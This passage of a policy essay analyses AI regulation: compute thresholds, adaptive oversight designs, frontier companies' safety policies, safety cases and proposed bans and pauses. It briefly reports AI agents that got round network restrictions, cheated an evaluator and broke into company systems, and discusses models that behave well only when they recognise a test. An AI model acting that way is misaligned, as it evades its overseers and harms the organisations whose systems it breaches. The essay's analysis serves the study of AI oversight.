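| Company revenue | Before training | A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell |
| Company spending on AI research | Before training | A small firm that cheaply copies a large model |
| Tested capabilities | After training | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
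| Number of users | After release | A dangerous model that few people use |

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing, and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53 it would not have the additional duties of a large developer, but a company with the same model and a successful advertising business would. The revenue test makes more sense as a way to judge who can afford the paperwork. California applies it only to firms that already meet the computation test, so it can spare a firm some duties but can't impose them on an advertising business that trains no large models.

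A trigger based on a company's total AI spending would deal better with distillation, because the company would be covered whichever of its models it released. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations so that officials would not have to settle exactly which computation belongs to which model. However, a spending trigger would be a poor way to catch the cheap copies that other firms make later.

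Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. Their main weakness as a first filter is that a developer has to train the model before anyone can test it. Somebody must also decide which tests count, how hard to probe for hidden abilities and what score is too high, so the trigger depends on much of the judgement that a simple rule is supposed to avoid. As a compromise, earlier versions of SB 1047 also covered models below the compute threshold whose abilities matched those expected of models above it. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because it could catch unusually efficient models.

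A trigger loses its main advantage if outsiders can't read it. By October 2026 the Trump administration had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered.

### A filter or a prohibition

Heim and Koessler would use a threshold to decide which models need testing, then let the results decide what safeguards a developer must add. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), would make the threshold itself a prohibition. Its proposed treaty would work as follows:

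| Computation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the compute limit, or of Llama 3.1, which used 38 times the limit. The institute says a training run at the limit would cost around $1 million.

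The paper argues that nobody knows how much computation would be enough to build a superintelligence, and that the world might not be able to contain one once it was built. It does not treat 10²⁴ operations as enough, or today's models as dangerous in that sense. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It also predicts that a treaty would take a year or two to come into force, by which time developers could do more with the same computation.

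An imperfect compute threshold does more damage as a prohibition than as a filter that selects models for testing. Suppose 100 models are above the threshold and five are dangerous. A filter puts 95 harmless models through unnecessary tests, while a prohibition deprives people of all 95. If two models below the threshold are also dangerous, both designs miss them. Supporters of a filter can accept many false alarms because later tests correct them. A prohibition has no later stage, so its supporters have to believe that the models it misses are tolerable and that the ones it stops are worth losing. A prohibition also gives developers a much stronger reason to find ways to do more with less computation.

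The institute's answer to that last problem makes the proposal far less simple. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods, and monitors would check that approved runs used only methods that existed before it took effect. Governments would also have to keep track of chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the institute admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a group that small. The prohibition is defined by one number, but governments would have to watch chips, code and researchers to keep that number meaningful.

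Thresholds in proposed treaties also vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals, only four of which specified thresholds. One prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest limit. These limits, like those in existing laws, are all powers of ten. That fits Schelling's idea that people settle on conspicuous points when they have no other basis for deciding where to stop.

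### The numbers have barely moved

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. A regulator might lower it because better training methods make smaller models more dangerous, or raise it because cheaper computation brings smaller firms under the rule. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be another reason to raise it. An agency required to update its threshold therefore still has to decide whether it is more worried about missing a dangerous model or burdening a firm.

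European governments have mostly worried about the burden. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Union amended other parts of the AI Act that May, but in October the threshold was still 10²⁵.

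In the United States, a safety bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic would also set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute used for the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If he is right about the leading models, they are also about ten times above California's threshold. Sacks has a good argument about cost, but a low threshold may still be useful if dangerous abilities are spreading to smaller models.

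California has made its compute threshold harder to change than earlier proposals would have. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which has to pass a bill to adopt them. American officials raised the old supercomputer limit six times between 1994 and 2000. California's threshold was still 10²⁶ in late 2026, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treated which companies to cover as a question the state still had to work out.

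According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test would do badly on all three, even if it matched the danger much better. The department is therefore more likely to recommend changing the number of operations than replacing the compute threshold with another kind of trigger.

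## Adaptive oversight of AI: designs and record

Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which AI models to examine, but not what to require of the developers or when to change those requirements. Researchers have designed several systems for revising AI rules as evidence arrives, but most have not been implemented. The closest working examples are the EU AI Act, which includes powers to update its rules, and AI companies' own safety policies.

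### How the designs would work

| Design | Who judges | What they need to know | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates and scheduled review | The legislature | Whether the rule reduced harm | A useful rule lapses, or a useless one survives a token review |
| Several triggers for revision | Many bodies can start a review, and lawmakers decide | Incidents, test results and new abilities | False alarms keep the law unsettled |
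| Regulation built around learning | An agency that also reviews its own methods | Evidence from the whole life of a rule | The agency studies the wrong danger |
| Management-based duties | The company makes a plan and a regulator inspects it | How the company works in practice | Good paperwork hides bad practice |
| Licensed private regulators | Private firms judge developers, and the government judges the private firms | Whether developers meet a public target | Lenient regulators win customers |
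| Early-warning system | A public coordinator and expert groups | Comparable data from every large developer | Safeguards tighten too late, or restrict a safe model |

Dickinson and Frazier would put three clauses in any AI statute. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays it until, for example, the regulator has staff who can evaluate what companies submit. A review clause specifies in advance who will study the law's effects, by what measures, and which findings should lead to a change.

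These clauses also give opponents new ways to stop a law. An American statute normally stays in force unless the House, the Senate and the President agree to repeal it (or Congress overrides a veto), but a statute with a sunset clause expires unless they agree to renew it. Legislators who dislike a law with a sunrise clause can keep it from taking effect by refusing to fund the staff. The clauses therefore make most sense to people who think, as Dickinson and Frazier do, that a bad AI law is more dangerous than no law.

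Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, checked eight recent EU digital laws for 14 features that would help them adapt. Most of the laws require officials to collect some data on their effects, but only two require companies to report in machine-readable form. Under all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision. Schrepel proposes letting national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start one too when a measure crosses a preset threshold. Basic rights and liability would stay in the statute, while officials could quickly change details such as compute limits.

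More triggers also mean more false alarms. If five bodies each demand one needless review every ten years, the law will undergo a needless review every two years on average, which makes it harder for companies to plan. Schrepel's survey covers what the laws permit, which may differ from how officials use them.

In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that regulators should expect to misjudge a new technology at first. They recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour but neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They want agencies to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and to keep improving how they learn from it. This is good advice, but the essay doesn't settle who would have to act on the evidence. Agencies could also keep gathering evidence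 about the wrong risk, as the railway authorities might have done with suffocation.

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argued for management-based duties in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*. A company would identify the risks of its own system, write a plan to control them, carry it out, and revise it when something went wrong. The regulator would check both the plan and whether the company followed it. Coglianese and Crum compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only if somebody holds the other end. Some evidence from other industries suggests that the approach can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although the advantage faded after about six years.

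Hadfield's *AI safety and governance* describes a proposal for "regulatory markets" that she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set a target, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon. It would then license private regulators, which would charge developers for their services and compete to find better ways of meeting the target. This could attract expertise that a government agency can't afford. But developers may prefer a lenient regulator, much as English builders could choose among private inspectors before the Grenfell fire. The government would have to notice the leniency, which would be hard if the target concerned a rare catastrophe, because several years without one would be very weak evidence that a regulator was strict enough.

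In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from the Basel III bank rules to design an early-warning system for models that developers use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a public coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports, look for the same problem at other companies, and pass each report to an expert group with a prepared response, such as disconnecting the model from networks.

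Mehta would also set safeguards partly by formula. One measure, which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do, is

**E = C × A × R**

C is the computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy compared with that of the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach compared with that of the most widely used one. Suppose a model has C = 2 × 10²⁶, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1, so E is 10²⁵. If the developer connects the model to more of its own systems and R rises to 0.4, E rises to 4 × 10²⁵ and the developer must add safeguards. Under an ordinary compute threshold, this change would have no effect because the model received no further training.

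A weakness of the formula is that A and R are relative. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous, A falls to 0.25 and the first model's score halves, although that model is no safer. If every developer's models became more autonomous together, the scores might not rise, and Mehta most wants to detect such industry-wide changes. Mehta would also watch the results of dangerous-capability tests, which might catch what the formula missed.

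Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary public access, which gives developers a reason to grant outsiders more access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders and proposes a voluntary trial, since no American agency can require such reports.

Few governments have tried any of these designs on the most advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible regulator for Britain that would enforce broad principles, but Britain still has no such body.

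### How the European Union has updated its AI law

Legislators made their most successful revision to the AI Act before it became law. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, with strict duties for uses such as medicine and policing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, didn't fit these categories, because the same model could help diagnose an illness or write a poem. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with the compute threshold as its trigger. If the Act had passed two years earlier, this change would have required a new law. Broad wording alone would not have solved the problem, because the categories were wrong.

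Under the final Act, the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses without new legislation, just as it can change the compute threshold. It must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and most other parts every four years. But Schrepel points out that if there is a technological breakthrough, the Commission may propose changes but doesn't have to.

For general-purpose models, the European Union left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and civil society groups. The experts finished it in July 2025, over two months late and about three weeks before the duties took effect. Companies can show that they are obeying the law by following the code or by other means. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires each company to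 write a safety framework and report on how it applies the framework to each model, so companies still make many of the safety judgments themselves. Because the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, there is little evidence yet of how well it checks the companies' work.

The main revision since the Act passed was a delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk uses, and legislators agreed in May 2026. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards were late and companies would have had to guess what the law required. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators also saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed Europe to go easier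 on American companies. They defend the idea of revising the Act regardless of the politics. But legislators could not have learned from the results of these duties, which had not yet begun.

The Act also promotes regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision and get advice on the law. Each member state was supposed to have one by August 2026, but the same amendment postponed that deadline. Spain started early, chose 12 projects in 2025, and published 16 guides to the Act at the end of that year. In the United States, Utah's AI office studied mental-health chatbots before the state passed a law on them in 2025. Sandboxes have produced useful guidance and at least one better-informed law.

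There is less evidence that sandboxes make products safer. The best-known study, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining. The study did not measure whether customers were better protected.

### Promises to stop

Company safety policies test adaptive oversight more directly, because AI models have approached or reached thresholds that their developers set years ago. In a typical policy, a company names a dangerous ability and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies.

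Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). It removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and no company could meet the highest security levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

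The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals, publicly grades its progress toward them, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar promise. The text supports the defenders, but the critics have the better argument about the policy's value. Outsiders can't rely on a promise to stop if the company can withdraw it once stopping becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters most.

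OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The new position on "high risk" models was less of a change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a powerful but well-protected model could already have met it. The exception for rivals was a clearer loosening, because a competitor's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

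OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in its framework, and said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and monitoring. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the new version better organised than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework, which reached its fourth version in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes new warning levels that apply before a model becomes severely dangerous, and better protection against theft by insiders. But the reviewer notes that the company doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, who can block a release, or when outsiders will check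 its work. Google DeepMind can easily meet commitments based on such vague levels, because it decides what the levels mean.

### Thresholds that are hard to read

Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk shows why a company might want to replace a threshold with judgement. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

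Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway in May 2025, keeping that promise without being sure it had to. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the matching security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history. It also admits to small lapses in the policy's first year, such as completing a set of tests three days late. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

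A precise threshold does not help much if nobody can measure the quantity precisely. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

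On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But it had withheld some of its forecasts from the public, so outsiders could not check the decision.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. This rule depends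 mostly on the calendar, whereas the promise the company had dropped depended on difficult judgements about safety. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure.

OpenAI faced a similar test with its model Astra. *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI applied its threshold to a valuable product and added safeguards, but it decided for itself when those safeguards were good enough.

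The most serious known failure happened during testing, before any release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got round network restrictions between May and July 2026, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then began to rewrite its framework and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent extra computation. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, since OpenAI learned from an error that people survived.

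| Company | Threshold or promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | Applied in May 2025, despite doubt about whether the model required them | Kept, with a narrower security standard |
| Anthropic | Test models every three months | Changed to six months in October 2024 | Loosened |
| Anthropic | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | Removed in February 2026 | Replaced by judgement |
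| Anthropic | Act when AI doubles the pace of progress | Declared met in November 2026 | Threshold applied, with the company still working out what follows |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above medium risk | Changed in April 2025 to a test of whether safeguards are sufficient | Replaced by judgement |
| OpenAI | Stronger safeguards for critical cyber abilities | Applied to Astra in September 2026 | Kept, with OpenAI judging the safeguards |
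| Google DeepMind | Safeguards at critical levels of ability | Earlier warning levels added in April 2026 | Tightened, but loosely defined |

### Safety cases for AI

The operator of an oil platform can base a safety case on decades of records about leaks and valves, but an AI developer has much less evidence to use. The developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model has no tendency to try. As models become more capable, the first argument gets harder to make, so the case depends more on the other two.

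Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most developed examples. Its argument about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, about its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each of these supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" for such misalignment.

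Four kinds of moderate evidence that a model is safe can together make a strong case if they are independent. If each would look reassuring half the time even for a dangerous model, all four would look reassuring together only one time in 16. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, several kinds of evidence could fail together, and the true figure could be close to one in two. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Different kinds of evidence about an oil platform's safety can also fail together, but its equipment does not behave differently during inspections.

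The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's model. This review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy. Outside reviewers are therefore essential. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust that oversees its mission the power to approve which outside reviewers the company chooses.

### Drift and lock-in

Critics of adaptive regimes say that they need skilled, independent staff and tend to drift towards what companies want. The record gives both objections some support. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This may be true in principle, but the Commission's evaluation unit is small, and a single risk report can contain dozens of linked technical claims. METR had the skill to challenge Anthropic's figures and published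 its disagreement, but it could not publish everything it saw and had no power to delay a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

When companies changed their policies, they mostly weakened the promises that could have stopped training or a release, and strengthened those that required more testing, security or reporting. This pattern could reflect drift. It could also reflect learning, if the early promises were impossible to keep and the later measures protect people better. The companies gave plausible reasons, but they chose both the new terms and when to change them. A law with the same thresholds would have been just as hard to apply, but a company could not have relaxed it alone.

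Fixed rules have the opposite problem, because their early mistakes can last for decades. From 1975, California required the foam in furniture to resist a small flame. Manufacturers added flame-retardant chemicals to comply, and did so nationwide because California is such a large market. Researchers later linked some of the chemicals to health problems, but the state didn't replace the flame test until 2013. The AI Act's original categories might also have lasted if ChatGPT had arrived after the vote.

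How hard a rule is to change depends partly on who wants to change it. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI within about six months, once large companies and the American government wanted a delay. It has not changed the compute threshold, although that would be easier to do. People harmed by a weak rule may find it much harder to get it revised than companies burdened by a strict one.

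Stock exchanges avoid some of both problems by halting trading when prices fall by an amount set in advance, then letting people decide what to do. Nobody has to argue about the threshold during a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop AI systems, and argue that companies should publish whether anyone has ever used or tested such a stop. They would begin with a smaller step, a public record of who made each important decision. They studied 50 older safeguards, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. A list like this can't show how many single rules never developed further.

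## Bans, pauses and layered plans: the contest over AI law

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would combine risk assessments, outside tests and a waiting period. On the same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. All three proposals mix requirements an inspector could check with requirements that call for judgment, although the first looks like a simple rule, the second like an adaptive regime and the third like a broad principle.

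### A ban with an agency inside it

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One is an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind. People who tried to break or evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

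The rest of the bill sets up adaptive oversight, which relies on judgement. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. With advice from a board of experts, the agency would then monitor the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of any it found. Superintelligence would stay illegal, but developers of weaker models would move from a pause to expert review.

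When the pause ended would depend on what officials did, regardless of whether the danger had changed. An administration that wanted development to resume could quickly write minimal rules. Legislators who wanted the pause to last could refuse to fund the agency, just as opponents of a law with a sunrise clause can keep it from taking effect.

### What an inspector would measure

Suppose an inspector gives a model 100 tasks. It beats the average adult on 90 of them, the average professional on 60 and the best specialist on 15. If "a broad range" means more than half, the model counts as a superintelligence when compared with average adults or professionals, but not when compared with the best specialists. The summary doesn't specify which group to use. The inspector also has to choose the tasks, and a list full of mathematics and programming would give a different result from one full of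 negotiation and childcare.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broad, since the term usually means more than matching people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", so on a broad reading the ban might cover models that companies sell today.

The words "easily be modified" make the inspector's job harder. A model that fails the test might pass after someone gives it better tools, so the inspector has to predict what other people could do with it. The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Inspectors would have to test separate abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and judge whether they would together be enough to do so.

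The bill's full text contains a broader prohibition, according to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. The article argues that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have.

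The article also objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do instead of harm it has done. That objection would also rule out speed limits and cladding bans, which penalize people before any harm occurs. A stronger objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A researcher who believed that a model fell short of the definition could still face prison if a jury thought they had ignored an obvious risk. Montana's highest court struck down "reasonable and prudent" as too vague for a speeding ticket, so a vague definition that carries 20 years in prison would probably face a challenge too.

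Supporters of the ban have a reasonable argument for covering precursors. If officials can recognise a superintelligence only after somebody has built it, a law that applies only from that point may come too late. The sponsors also cited the abilities of today's models as a reason for the bill, so they may well want it to cover those models. But this makes the bill a ban on much of current AI development, which a voter who wants to ban superintelligence may not want.

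Lawmakers could also avoid the word "superintelligence" by banning something easier to observe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, for example, would limit training computation. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which help build still better ones. According to Reason, the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the term would cover engineers using a coding agent to improve training software, or the agent running experiments and picking the best results. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but supporters of the ban would have to answer the same questions.

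| What the law forbids | What an inspector would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches people across many tasks | Scores on a chosen set of tasks | The result depends on which tasks and which people |
| AI with a precursor trait | Tests for each trait | Existing models may already have several |
| Training above a fixed amount of computation | Chips, their speed and running time | Developers learn to do more with less |
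| Using a recent model for AI research | The model's age and records of its use | Companies can hide use or update models in small steps |

The definitions in the last two rows are easier to check because they don't require anyone to measure intelligence. But they also have less to do with the danger, because an old model might be dangerous and a large new one might not be.

### Amodei's five requirements

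Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Each requirement has a part that officials could check quickly and a part they would have to judge.

| Requirement | Quick to check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | Whether the company wrote an assessment | Whether the assessment is sound |
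| Submit models to government or licensed testers | Whether the tests took place | Whether they would reveal a danger |
| Give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee | Whether they have passes and accounts | Whether they see what matters |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | How many days have passed | Which models are capable enough to count |
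| Hold back models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards | Whether the government has issued an order | Whether the risk is unacceptable |

The waiting period comes closest to a simple rule. Amodei points out that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and nobody proposes to ban that. At the other end of the range, a model might build its successor without any human help or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. A law has to draw a line between the two, and the waiting period does this by counting days. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait ends on 30 April.

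However, the count applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone still has to judge what is significant. Suppose a company updates its model every two weeks, and each update makes it 2 per cent better on some measure. No single update looks significant, but after 26 of them the model is 67 per cent better. Unless the law required comparing each update with the model from several months earlier, a company could avoid the wait by improving its model only in small steps.

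Even to enforce a rule that depends on the calendar, inspectors would also need to know what a company's chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Lifland proposes that companies first report how they divide their computation between research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports.

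In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland uses a forecasting model to estimate how much time the wait would gain. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in place throughout. These are middle estimates with a wide range, and they depend on assumptions about a process nobody has yet observed.

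Amodei's plan also lets the government block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This is the risk duty in another form. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland supports the power but expects disputed judgements anyway, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Even if a procedure makes officials explain their decisions, they will still lack the measurements they need.

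### Britain's line in the sand

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office gave Burnham's principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This is easy to understand, but it is hard to say what would break it. A car that brakes before its driver can react acts without a person's decision, yet most people would say the driver is in control. An AI agent that runs experiments overnight is a harder case, because its owner can switch it off but may not find out what it has done until morning. An inspector could confirm that somebody has the authority to stop the agent, but it is much harder to tell whether that person would notice a problem in time. The same is true of officials who sign off an algorithm's decisions.

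Britain hopes to turn the principle into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The government has described four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims for oversight, although Burnham's phrase "a line in the sand" suggests a prohibition. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, which may make the compact more checkable.

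The same announcement includes a separate cybersecurity bill with a much more definite rule, which would require essential services, such as water and energy suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The contrast fits McCubbins and colleagues' argument that legislators write a specific outcome into law when they know what they want. Vagueness may also help Burnham get an agreement, since governments that disagree about nearly everything in AI policy can all endorse human control and then decide that their own companies already comply.

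### Stopping now or stopping on a signal

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether a pause should wait for evidence of danger. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game than one triggered by tests of what models can do, but he still preferred the conditional version. A conditional pause lets society keep the benefits of new models until such evidence appears, but it works only if the tests detect the danger in time and somebody acts on the result.

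Suppose the next generation of models has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that, under a conditional pause, tests would detect the danger in time in 60 per cent of cases, and companies would then stop in 80 per cent of those. The conditional pause would prevent 48 per cent (0.6 × 0.8) of the disasters, leaving a risk of about 10 per cent. An unconditional pause that everyone obeyed would remove the risk while it lasted, but there is an 80 per cent chance that it would delay safe models. On these figures, someone who expects a dangerous model to cause ordinary harm might choose the conditional pause, but someone who expects it to kill everyone probably would not.

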